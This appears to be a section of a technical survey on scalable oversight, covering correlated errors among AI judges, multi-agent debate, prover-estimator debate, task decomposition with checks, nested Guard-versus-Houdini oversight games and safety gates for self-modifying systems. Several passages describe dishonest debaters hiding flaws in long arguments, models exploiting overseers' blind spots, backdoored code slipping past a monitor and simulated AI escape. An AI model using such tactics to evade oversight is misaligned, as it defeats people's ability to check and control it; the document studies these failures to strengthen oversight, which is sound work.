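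Whatever the cause, shared mistakes raise the false-accept rate, α. Suppose a judge accepts an answer when it matches the judge's own, and the judge also errs on 70% of the questions the producer gets wrong. If both give the same wrong answer on 60% of those shared errors, α is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and with β = 0.9 the likelihood ratio is 2.1. If they give the same wrong answer on only a third of them, α falls to 0.23 and the likelihood ratio rises to 3.9.

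Kim and colleagues found that such judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because they gave credit for mistakes they would have made too. The judges underrated stronger models, because they marked correct answers wrong whenever they had the question wrong themselves.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models are with a score that adjusts for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. Two independent models that are each right 70% of the time on four-option questions would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3/3 = 52% of answers. If they agree on 76%, which is halfway from 52% to 100%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models assign to each option.

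Nine judges then marked various models' free-text answers to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after allowing for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the Llama model scored higher than Qwen2.5-7B on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

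Excluding a model from judging its own work is therefore not enough to remove the bias. Goel and colleagues also found that leading models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

Shared errors can make a panel less accurate than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote couldn't identify which one. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

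### Votes from repeated samples

A simpler way to form a panel is to ask one model the same question many times. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) took 25 samples per question from each of five open models, using yes-or-no questions about facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events. Majority voting did not consistently improve on a single sample. Weighting the votes by the models' stated confidence didn't reliably help either. The models were much better at predicting how other models would vote than at judging whether an answer was right.

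Pooling all five models gave 125 votes per question but did not reliably improve results. On questions about events after the models' training, every method did about as well as tossing a coin, as we should expect if no model had useful evidence about the outcome.

In one experiment, the researchers showed models 10,000 strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D after each, though there was no right answer. Some pairs of models still made the same choice more often than their individual preferences for certain letters would explain, with correlations of up to 0.35. Shared factual knowledge can't explain this, so the models must also have similar habits in how they respond to meaningless input. The experiment didn't measure how much these habits contribute to mistakes on real questions.

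These tests used only 35 expert questions and 100 questions of each other kind, so they could easily miss a gain of a few points. They also provide little evidence about problems that require long calculations, where voting over repeated samples can remove careless mistakes.

### What panels can still add

Comparing a panel with its best member sets a high standard, because someone has to know which member is best. Kohli identified Qwen3-32B as the best judge by scoring all nine against human labels. A supervisor without those labels might have picked any of them, and the panel beat the average judge by 4.5 points. Kohli similarly notes that an earlier study by Verga and colleagues, which favoured panels of small, diverse models, compared them with the average individual judge. On three further sets of questions in Kohli's study, however, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points.

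Some of the panel's errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because the label counted as correct was people's most common answer. A third of Kohli's sentence pairs came from those on which people disagreed most. On 22 of the 51 pairs that all nine judges got wrong, fewer than half of the people had chosen the correct label.

But ambiguity can't explain most of the overlap between judges. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the AI panel's effective size was only 2.67. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses and the answer key doesn't depend on a poll, it was 1.99. Kohli also estimated that panels of people have about twice the effective size of the AI panel, but this comparison favours people because their own votes determined the correct answers.

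A panel with a small effective size can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of 21 judges at Amazon, made from seven models with three prompts each, to check whether product descriptions supported statements such as "the colour is silver". The average error correlation was 0.36, which gives an effective size of about 2.6, yet the majority vote was more accurate than any single judge. Using different models helped more than using different prompts. Three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

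The panel matched the reference labels 95% of the time, but this figure overstates its accuracy. Every product already had a label from the program that generated its description. When the panel agreed with that label, as it did for 89% of products, the researchers accepted the label without review. Experts chose the label only when the panel and the program disagreed.

To check this shortcut, an expert reviewed 400 of the accepted labels and overturned 12 of the 300 on which the judges had been divided, but none of the 100 on which they had been unanimous. Finding no errors in 100 cases is good evidence, although the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. The generating program had also agreed with the panel on these labels, which served as a further test.

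Choosing judges that complement one another can reduce errors slightly further. Turkmen and colleagues started with the most accurate model, then repeatedly added the one whose answers gave the most information about the truth beyond what the chosen models' answers already provided. On the medical questions, five models chosen this way were wrong 16.3% of the time, compared with 17.0% for panels chosen by accuracy alone and about 17% for the best single model.

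The method needs labelled examples to learn what each combination of votes means, and larger panels need many more examples. On a set of general-knowledge questions, the error rate fell to 14.1% with six models but rose to 17.1% with all thirteen, which was worse than the best model alone. Thirteen yes-or-no votes can form 8,192 patterns, and the researchers had only 8,000 labelled examples.

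## Debate between models

Debate lets models respond to each other, whereas the judges on a panel vote without reading one another's reasons. Researchers use the word "debate" for two methods. In one, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own and then vote. In the other, two models defend opposite answers and a weaker judge chooses between them.

### Copies that exchange answers

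Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, offer a mathematical account of the exchange between copies. Each copy, or agent, keeps a positive number for every possible answer, which works like a tally of votes. To produce an answer, the agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution (a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1) and then picks an answer at random using those probabilities. Averaged over these draws, the chance of each answer is its share of the tally. If the correct answer has tally α₁ and all the tallies add up to S, the agent's belief in the correct answer is

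p = α₁/S

In each round, the agent reads n answers, including its own last one, and adds one to the tally for each. If c of them are correct, its new belief in the correct answer is (α₁ + c)/(S + n).

Suppose five agents each start with a tally of 3 for the correct answer and 2 for a wrong one, so that p = 0.6. On average, three of their five answers will be correct, so the average new belief is (3 + 3)/(5 + 5), or 0.6 again. In a particular debate, four correct answers would raise everyone's belief to 0.7, while only one correct answer would lower it to 0.4.

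The general proof needs a symmetry condition: the agent's belief must equal the average belief of the agents it reads. The expected number of correct answers is then np, and since α₁ = pS,

expected new belief = (pS + np)/(S + n) = p

The other agents in this debate are no more likely to be right than the agent reading their answers, so reading them does not, on average, move that agent towards the truth. Its belief in the correct answer is a martingale, meaning that the expected next value equals the present value. An informative check, by contrast, raises the log-odds of a correct answer on average.

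The condition holds when identical agents all read everyone's answers, because their tallies stay identical. It can fail when agents read only some of the others' answers. Choi and colleagues give the example of four agents in a ring, each of which reads its own answer and those of its two neighbours. All four start with a belief of 1/2 in the correct answer, but only one gives it. After one round, that agent and its neighbours have a belief of 2/5, while the agent opposite has 1/5. In the next round, the opposite agent's belief is expected to rise because it reads its neighbours' answers, their beliefs are expected to fall because they read its answer, and the average over the ring is expected to stay the same.

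Debate can make the final vote less accurate even when the average belief stays constant. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68.3% of the time. After one round of the debate above, the majority is right 66.7% of the time. Each agent is still right 60% of the time, but all five have now read the same answers and tend to be right or wrong together, which weakens the vote, as correlated errors do on a panel.

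### Debate against a plain vote

Choi and colleagues compared the two methods on seven sets of questions, covering arithmetic, medicine, logic, common sense and other subjects. They used five copies of a model, and in the main form of debate every copy read all the others' answers. The average accuracies were:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
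| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Qwen's average depends heavily on 100 arithmetic questions, where a plain vote was right 99% of the time and a vote after two rounds of debate was right 76% of the time. On the other six sets, the two methods were nearly equal, at 73.2% and 73.4%. Llama did worse with debate even when the arithmetic questions were excluded. With three copies of GPT-4 on four of the sets, one round of debate changed accuracy by at most one percentage point in either direction.

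The individual agents' accuracy stayed roughly flat from one debate round to the next on most question sets, as the theory predicts. But on arithmetic, a Qwen agent working alone was right on 81% of the questions, while the average agent in the first round of debate was right on only 54%. The theory doesn't explain this drop, which came before accuracy leveled off. On formal logic, Qwen's agents kept getting worse, from 49% in the first round to 40% in the fifth.

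Some earlier evidence for debate may have come from faulty scoring. Choi and colleagues found that debate scored 75% and voting 67% on a set of school mathematics problems when they used an older method to extract answers from the models' text. When they told the agents to put their final answers in a fixed format, debate scored 89% and voting 94%.

They also tried to bias the debate towards correct answers. In one version, an agent that reached the correct answer kept it permanently. Five rounds of this debate raised Qwen's average to 82.9%, well above the vote, but this version needed the answer key to determine which answers to keep. Two practical versions used the majority's answer in place of the key. Both beat ordinary debate on average, but neither beat the plain vote.

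### Giving correct answers an advantage

Real agents read reasons as well as answers, and a good reason may persuade an agent that was outvoted. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the martingale result with a 2025 analysis by Hu and colleagues, in which a single correct starting answer can spread through the group. That analysis assumes that at least one response fits the truth better than it fits any rival explanation, and that the agents weigh responses accordingly. In the martingale model, agents can only count how many others gave each answer. The disagreement is therefore about whether a correct answer is more persuasive than a wrong one.

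Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add this possibility to the model. After reading the others' answers, each agent also adds a fixed weight m to its tally according to its own critique of them. Let δ be the average weight that the critique gives the correct answer, minus mp, the amount it would receive if the critique merely repeated the agent's belief. If each of the n answers it reads still counts as one vote, then

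expected new belief = p + δ/(S + m + n)

In the example with five agents, suppose the critique has a weight of 1 and favours the correct answer 80% of the time. Then δ = 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and the expected belief in the correct answer rises from 0.60 to 0.618. The next round adds about one more percentage point, because the tallies have grown and new evidence changes the belief less. If the critique favours wrong answers, δ is negative and debate lowers the expected belief in the correct answer.

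Liu and colleagues trained models to improve this critique. A model first answers a mathematics problem several times. The training program then shows it two of its own solutions, usually with its most common and second most common answers, and rewards it for reaching the correct answer. For five copies of Qwen3-8B-Base with ordinary reasoning training, one round of debate lowered the score from 54.2% by voting to 53.6%. With the additional training, debate raised it from 56.7% to 61.6%. Smaller models gained less. On most problem sets, accuracy rose in the early rounds of debate and later fell.

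This is good evidence that debate can improve on a vote among the same five agents. But those agents write ten answers in total, and the extra computation might be more useful elsewhere. A vote over the trained 8B model's own answers averaged 65.0%, compared with 61.6% for debate. That vote used 32 answers for each competition problem and four for each problem in an easier set, so it had an advantage on the competition problems, where it used about three times as many answers as debate.

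Stated confidence can also break the symmetry. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each agent rates its certainty from 0 to 10, and answers with higher ratings count for more. If correct answers carry a weight of 1.2 in the five-agent example and wrong ones 0.8, one round raises the expected belief from 0.60 to 0.64. With the weights reversed, it falls to 0.56. Confidence therefore helps only when correct answers tend to get higher ratings, and language models are often confident when they are wrong. Zhu and colleagues trained their models to rate their own certainty accurately and to use the other agents' ratings.

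They also started debates with more varied answers by drawing ten and keeping the five that differed most from one another. This raised the chance that at least one starting answer was correct from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama. Variety can't help agents that only count votes. For example, if eight of ten answers are correct and the other two are wrong in different ways, the selection keeps both wrong answers and only three correct ones. The proof that variety helps assumes that debates with more distinct answers succeed at least as often, which requires agents to recognise a correct answer.

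Varied starts beat a plain vote on most of the question sets, but lost by about two points with both models on the full set of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Combining varied starts with trained confidence did better. On the GPQA science questions, which were not used in training, it raised Llama's score from 29.0% with a plain vote to 35.2%. But varied starts alone reached 32.1%, and varied starts with a model trained to combine answers without confidence ratings reached 35.0%. The ratings therefore added almost nothing there.

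### The Reasoning Trap

A debate can keep most of its correct answers while its reasons drift away from the evidence. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Kwan Soo Shin applies the data-processing inequality to this problem. Let E be the evidence that the agents receive at the start and Oₜ everything they write in round t. If each round depends only on the round before, the process forms a Markov chain, E → O₀ → O₁ → O₂, and

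I(E; Oₜ₊₁) ≤ I(E; Oₜ)

The agents' text can then never regain information about the evidence that an earlier round lost.

Shin tested 16 methods with GPT-4o on 300 claims from SciFact, a collection of scientific claims paired with research abstracts. A program measured how well the evidence supported each response by splitting the response into single claims and scoring each one by its similarity to a passage in the evidence, or zero if the passage did not imply it. A single answer without debate had an accuracy of 58.8% and a support score of 0.349. A debate format called DebateCV had an accuracy of 51.7%, which is 12% lower, and a support score of 0.200, which is 43% lower. Support fell proportionally much more than accuracy, although a loss of seven percentage points in accuracy is not negligible.

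Another format, which ended in a majority vote, scored 0.006 for support. This score is weak evidence about the agents' reasoning because the final output was a verdict of about 30 characters, with almost no claims to score.

The theorem doesn't apply if the agents can reread the source, because the evidence then affects every round directly. An agent can recover in round three a fact that everyone dropped in round two, so information about the evidence can rise again, up to the amount in the evidence itself. Shin proves a version of this point and uses it to design a method that consults the evidence at each step. But many ordinary debates already let agents reread the evidence. The prompt that Choi and colleagues used repeats the whole question in every round, and for a mathematics problem the question is all the evidence. Shin treats the SciFact debates as closed, but the paper doesn't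 include the prompts needed to confirm this.

The experiments also suggest that lost information isn't the main cause of the low scores. In a format called SocraSynth, support fell from 0.156 in the first round to 0.125 in the fourth, then rose slightly in the fifth. The first-round score was already less than half the baseline, so most of the gap existed before the agents had exchanged any arguments. Adding document retrieval to debate didn't improve the score, which was 0.204 with retrieval and 0.213 without it. The instruction to argue may itself lead models to write claims that go beyond their sources.

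Shin's method, which consults the evidence at each step, brought the support score back to 0.343, but its accuracy was 48.2%, lower than DebateCV's. A response can follow its evidence closely and still reach the wrong verdict, so the support score is a poor substitute for checking the answer. The theorem also concerns information about the evidence and does not apply directly to accuracy. Even in a closed debate, further computation can make the remaining information easier to use, as it can when a model reviews its own answer.

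### Two debaters and a judge

The second kind of debate is meant to help someone who isn't taking part in it. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 in *AI Safety via Debate*. Two models give different answers to a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks a winner, and training rewards each model for winning. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie, so the best strategy is to tell the truth.

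An opponent helps because it can direct the judge's attention. Suppose a 500-page report is either sound or contains one fatal mistake, and the judge has time to read one page. If she picks a page at random, she will miss the mistake 99.8% of the time, so her acceptance is almost no evidence that the report is sound. Now suppose an opponent chooses the page. It finds the mistake in 90% of flawed reports, and the judge recognises a real mistake 90% of the time. When the opponent has no real mistake to show, it points to a harmless passage, which she wrongly judges to be a fatal mistake 15% of the time. She then accepts 85% of sound reports and 17.5% of flawed ones, so her acceptance multiplies the odds that the report is sound by 4.9.

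The report contains the same information with or without an opponent, but an opponent lets the judge use more of it. The benefit depends on how well the opponent finds mistakes. If it found them in only 10% of flawed reports, the judge's acceptance would multiply the odds that a report is correct by just 1.1.

Irving and colleagues also made a theoretical argument for debate. They considered a judge limited to computations whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. With one adviser, this judge can settle problems in the class NP, whose proposed solutions are quick to check. With two debaters who play perfectly, the judge can settle problems in PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve when its memory use is limited in the same way, however long the computation takes.

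In a board game, for example, a single adviser might have to describe a reply to every possible defence to prove that a move wins. In a debate, the opponent picks the defence it considers best, the first debater replies, and they continue to the end of the game. The judge needs to look only at this one line of play and its final position. Her verdict is reliable because each side has an incentive to play its strongest moves, but a debater that overlooks the best defence can lose even when its answer is right.

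The 2018 paper included a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. A judge program that saw six randomly chosen pixels named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When two debaters chose the pixels to support rival answers, the judge was right 88.9% of the time. The debaters were search programs that could see the whole image, so the result demonstrated the principle but did not test arguments in ordinary language.

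### Experiments with judges

Later experiments mostly used questions about a long story that the debaters could read and the judge could not. The debaters could show the judge quotations from the story. These experiments often compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time.

Julian Michael and colleagues used human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without help, while weaker model judges were right 76% and 48% of the time. Judges' accuracy also improved when the debaters were made more persuasive.

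Debate looks especially good when compared with unaided judges, because the debaters' quotations show the judge parts of the story she otherwise couldn't see. A single honest adviser could also show her those parts. Comparing debate with consultancy, which has only one adviser, is a better measure of the value of an opponent, but the result depends on how often the adviser defends a wrong answer.

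Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), including mathematics, programming and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant's side was chosen at random. Debate was also clearly better than letting the judge answer directly when the judge couldn't read the source text, but the results were mixed on tasks where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. A judge who can't follow a calculation may not be able to tell which debater is right about it.

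Also in 2024, Samuel Arnesen and colleagues trained models to win debates against copies of themselves. Judges became more accurate when the debaters were trained, but not when single consultants were given the same kind of training. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues used disputed claims about Covid-19 instead of stories, and found that people judged the claims more accurately after a debate than after a session with one adviser. These studies support using debate to bring out evidence that the judge can understand, but they give much less support for using it on work whose decisive steps she can't follow.

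### Arguments too long to refute

Debate can fail even with a careful judge if the honest side can't find the mistake in the other side's argument. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this problem in 2020, after running debates between people, and called it "obfuscated arguments". A dishonest debater presents a long argument with a flaw somewhere in it. The honest debater has good reason to think the conclusion is false, but doesn't know which step is wrong.

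Suppose the dishonest debater's argument has 100 steps and exactly one is false. If the honest debater challenges a step at random, it will pick a sound one 99 times out of 100, and the judge will see the challenge fail. The dishonest debater may not know where the flaw is either, but it only needs to produce an argument that is easier to write than to refute, which gives it an advantage over an equally capable opponent.

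Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true, but doesn't have to say which one is false. The prover then picks one and argues that its probability is too high or too low. The two models repeat this process on that claim until they reach one that the judge can check herself.

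In the example, the estimator can give every step a probability of 0.99. If the steps were independent, the chance that all 100 held would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the judge can doubt the conclusion even though each step looks sound. A prover that doesn't know where the flaw is gains nothing on average by claiming that 0.99 is too low, because one step in 100 is false. If the argument were sound, an honest prover could challenge the same estimate and show that the step was more certain.

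Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win this game with computing power comparable to its opponent's, provided the argument is stable. An argument is stable, roughly, if small errors in the probabilities of its smaller claims don't change the verdict on the main one. A chain of 100 steps that must all hold is unstable, because lowering each step's probability from 1 to 0.99 makes a certain conclusion more likely false than true. A conclusion that needs only 60 of 100 independent findings to hold would remain almost certain after the same change. The guarantee therefore suits arguments with several lines of support better than long chains in which every step is essential.

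## Breaking a task into parts and checking every part

In a debate, the judge follows one line of argument to a claim she can check. Another approach is to divide the whole task into small parts, solve every part and combine the results. Each part may be easy enough for a weak checker, but there are many parts, and a mistake in any one can make the final answer wrong.

### Iterated amplification

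Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed training models by breaking hard tasks into parts. Their method, iterated amplification, starts with a question too hard for a person to answer alone, such as which of two designs for a transit system is better. The person splits it into smaller questions about cost, usefulness and risk, gives each one to a copy of a model, and combines the copies' answers. Training then teaches the model to produce the combined answer by itself. In the next round, its copies are more capable, so the person can use them to answer harder questions.

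Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy tasks, with a fixed program in place of the person. In one task, the model saw a rule for rearranging up to 64 items and had to work out where an item would be after many applications of the rule. Applying the rule 40 times is the same as applying it 20 times and then 20 times more, so the program could replace a question about 40 applications with two questions about 20. The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to divide a question, while ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers.

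The method assumes that a person working with several copies can do better than one copy alone. It has no general way to catch a mistake that all the copies make, although it doesn't assume that their mistakes are independent. Accuracy fell slightly with each level of division, because a correct answer at one level depends on several correct answers from the level below.

In the toy tasks, the program could also look up basic facts, such as whether two points in a network were directly connected, and immediately get the true answer. In the shortest-path task, it used these facts to reject impossible suggestions. A person comparing transit designs would rarely have such a dependable check.

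### Reliability amplification

Christiano described the problem of accumulating errors in 2016. If a task takes ten decisions and each has an independent 1% chance of going badly wrong, the chance that at least one does is 9.6%. His proposed remedy, reliability amplification, has three copies of a model discuss each decision. Each copy proposes an action, and all three vote for the proposals they approve of.

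If each of the three copies independently goes wrong with probability ε, at least two go wrong with probability 3ε² − 2ε³, which is about 0.03% for ε = 1%. When only one copy goes wrong, the other two have to recognise the bad proposal and outvote it.

Christiano hoped to alternate between dividing tasks, which multiplies the error rate, and voting, which at best reduces it to roughly its square. Whether this cycle reduces errors depends on the initial error rate. A rate of 0.1% grows to 1% over ten decisions, and voting then cuts it to 0.03%. A rate of 1% grows to 9.6%, and voting cuts it only to 2.6%, so each cycle makes the system less reliable.

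These figures are for copies that go bad at random. In Christiano's model, each copy is either safe on every input or bad, and a newly drawn copy is unlikely to be bad. An input that misleads most of the copies would defeat the vote, just as it would on a panel. Christiano treated such inputs as a separate problem, which he called security amplification. He suggested dividing inputs into pieces so small that no copy would see enough to be misled, but later concluded that this couldn't work on its own.

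The vote also works only if good copies can agree. If there are 99 acceptable actions and one bad one, and each copy picks at random and can't recognise the others' good choices, voting can't push the error rate below 1%. A bad copy also mustn't be much more capable than the good ones, or it could steer the discussion.

### Voting through a million steps

Voting on every small step works well when errors are random. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Their system handled each move separately, asking a language model repeatedly until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. It completed the 20-disc puzzle, whose shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake.

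If each answer is right with probability p and all wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case, the vote picks the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

For p = 0.99, requiring a lead of three votes would give a 34% chance of completing all the moves without error, and requiring a lead of four would raise that chance to 99%.

The formula holds only if the right answer is the model's most likely answer at every step. If the model gave the right answer to just one of the million steps only 40% of the time, and the same wrong answer otherwise, voting until one answer led by four would pick the wrong answer and ruin the run five times in six. Meyerson and colleagues tried to avoid such cases by discarding badly formatted responses, which they took as a sign of faulty reasoning. They also divided the task into steps themselves, which is often the hard part of a real task.

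Dividing a task helps even without voting, because models make more mistakes as the text they must track grows. But information can get lost when one copy hands over to the next. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, weigh these effects using an illustrative model of a ledger with one transaction per step. With their values, a single agent would complete 100 transactions without error about twice in 100,000 attempts. Twenty agents handling five transactions each would succeed 16% of the time, even with a 2% loss at each handover.

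They then measured both effects for one real model on a ledger task and predicted that dividing the task would help when it had more than 10 transactions. Divided systems did better at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, with success rates within 9 percentage points of the predictions. No test was short enough to show whether the advantage began at 10.

### Aksu's recursion theorem

Aksu analyses tasks that split into parts, which split again, and so on down to parts that a solver handles directly. The result is a tree, in which every solving or combining step is a node. Suppose each split produces b parts, a part at the bottom is right with probability p, and a combining step is right with probability ρ when its inputs are right. If errors are independent, the reliability of a tree with d levels of splitting is

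r(d) = ρ × r(d − 1)ᵇ, with r(0) = p

For b = 3, p = 0.55 and ρ = 0.9, one level of splitting gives 0.9 × 0.55³ = 0.15. Two levels give 0.9 × 0.15³ = 0.003, and three give less than one in ten million.

Aksu's remedy is to check each node's result before passing it upwards. If each of N nodes errs with probability at most η when its inputs are right, the whole tree errs with probability at most Nη. Splitting each task into three parts over four levels gives 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 nodes. Guaranteeing 99% reliability with this bound requires η to be at most 0.01/121, or odds of about 12,100 to 1 that each node is right. Aksu assumes a 55% chance that each node is right before checking, including nodes that combine results. Seven independent acceptances with Λ = 4 multiply the starting odds of 1.22 by 4⁷ = 16,384, giving about 20,000 to 1. The tree then errs at most about 0.6% of the time.

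A tree four times as large needs only one more check per node. But the total work is larger than this suggests, because with β = 0.8 and α = 0.2, a correct result passes all seven checks only 21% of the time. The 121 nodes would need about 1,050 attempts and 2,900 checks, even if the system dropped each attempt at its first rejection. Scoring rejections as well as acceptances, as in Wald's test, would reduce this to about 220 attempts and 2,600 checks.

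Many systems repair a flagged step instead of replacing it. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives the reliability of a step after a repair as

p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

where c is the chance of flagging a wrong step, r the chance of then fixing it, f the chance of flagging a correct step, and b now the chance that the "repair" breaks it. Ten independent steps that are each right 95% of the time all succeed 60% of the time. If the checker leads to the repair of 60% of wrong steps and the breaking of 1% of correct ones, the figure rises to 74%. If it breaks 5% of correct steps, the figure falls to 50%, and the system would do better without a checker.

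### One blind spot, 121 nodes

The sum of the nodes' error probabilities never understates the chance of a failure, even if their errors are related. Two nodes that each fail 1% of the time cause a failure 2% of the time if they never fail together, 1.99% if they fail independently, and 1% if they always fail together. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) similarly notes that a chain of steps can be more accurate than independent errors would predict when its errors cluster on the same hard cases.

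The weak assumption concerns the seven checks at a single node, which must be conditionally independent. Suppose that every check accepts all correct work and a quarter of wrong work, so Λ is still 4. But 1% of wrong results fall in a blind spot that all the checks share, while the checks judge the other wrong results independently. However many checks a node receives, its odds of being right can't exceed

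0.55 / (0.45 × 0.01) = 122

Its error rate therefore stays above 0.8%, about 100 times the target. If different nodes err independently, the 121-node tree fails this often:

| Checks per node | All checks independent | Shared blind spot of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78% | 91% |
| 5 | 9% | 66% |
| 7 | 0.6% | 63% |
| 20 | Practically never | 63% |

Testing each check separately would again miss the difference, and the tree could not detect it while running. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) cites a proof by Bara that a program that receives only the checkers' reports cannot distinguish independent confirmations from repeated reports based on one source.

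For this tree to reach 99% reliability, at most about one in 10,000 wrong results could fall in the blind spot. Confirming such a low rate with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 results known to be wrong, none of which passed all the checks. AI judges share far more errors than that. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on a tenth of the items their panel got wrong. The limit also shrinks in proportion to the size of the tree, so it would be a tenth as large for a tree ten times the size.

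The 63% figure applies only if every node has to be right. In a comparison of transit designs, a wrong estimate of one minor cost might not change the conclusion. But checking the parts can miss errors in how they fit together. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI researchers could combine even correct findings into overconfident safety assessments. In Aksu's tree, the combining steps are checked too, but this helps only if the checker can recognise a bad combination.

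### Chains of overseers

A supervisor could divide the gap in ability between herself and the system she oversees into small steps, instead of dividing the task. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker of an even stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls this nested scalable oversight and estimates how often it would succeed.

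They had language models play four games between an overseer, called the Guard, and an opponent, called Houdini, that tries to defeat oversight. They rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess, on which a player rated D points below its opponent wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

A player rated 400 points below its opponent wins 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues took models' general ratings from a public ranking of chatbots and, for each game, fitted lines showing how skill as Guard or Houdini changed with those ratings.

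In a chain, every level must succeed, so they multiplied the levels' success rates. More levels make each gap smaller but add another chance to fail. If skill in a game rises point for point with general rating, and a Guard has an advantage of A points over a Houdini with the same general rating, a chain of n levels across a total gap of G succeeds with probability

[1 + 10^((G/n − A)/400)]⁻ⁿ

With a capability gap of G = 800 and a Guard's advantage of A = 400, oversight succeeds 9% of the time with one level, 25% with two, 33% with four and 27% with eight, so four is best. Without the Guard's advantage, it succeeds 1.0% of the time with one level and only 0.8% with two. Splitting the gap therefore helps only if overseeing is easier than evading oversight for equally capable models.

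The four games gave these results:

| Game | Guard's task | Who gains more from general ability | Best number of levels as the gap grows | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find a hidden killer | Guard | Increases | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Guard | Increases | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberate flaw in a program | Houdini | Two in a middle range, then one | 10.0% |
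| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Guard | Increases | 9.4% |

A Guard's success rate in these games is a poor guide to how much evidence its approval provides. Debate has by far the highest success rate, but a judge who tossed a coin would win half of all debates. In Backdoor Code, Houdini wins only if the Guard fails to flag its program, so a Guard that flagged every program would never lose, even though its verdicts would carry no information.

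The estimates also extrapolate well beyond the data. The models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, so Engels and colleagues could not test a 400-point gap. They tested only single levels of oversight, not a whole chain, and the Houdinis were ordinary models following instructions, not models trained to evade a Guard.

Multiplying the rates would be exact if each one came from a Guard that had passed the earlier levels. If the same weakness caused failures at several levels, those failures would tend to occur together, and the chain's success rate would be higher than the product of the separate rates. The greater danger is that the separate rates are too high, for example because a model has learned to exploit its Guard's blind spots.

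Repeating the process adds risk. If each use of the chain has an independent 1% chance of causing a permanent loss of control, the chance of still having control falls below one half after 69 uses.

### Checking a long series of self-modifications

A system that keeps changing its own parameters needs a gate that checks every change. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) asks whether such a gate could accept useful changes indefinitely while keeping the total risk finite. The answer depends on the evidence available to the gate.

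Suppose a gate uses a statistical classifier to score each proposed change. Scores for unsafe and safe changes follow bell curves of the same width, with averages one standard deviation apart. Scrivens allows false-accept rates that add up to 1 over a million changes, and the gate accepts the most safe changes if it sets the rate, α, to one in a million for each change. Its threshold must then be 4.75 standard deviations above the average unsafe score. That is 3.75 above the average safe score, so only 0.0087% of safe changes pass. Even if all million changes were safe, the gate would accept only about 87 of them. Scrivens compares this with a sound verifier, which never accepts an unsafe change and is assumed to accept half of the safe ones, or 500,000.

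Even the budget of 1 is high, because if every proposed change were unsafe, the classifier would accept at least one with probability 63%.

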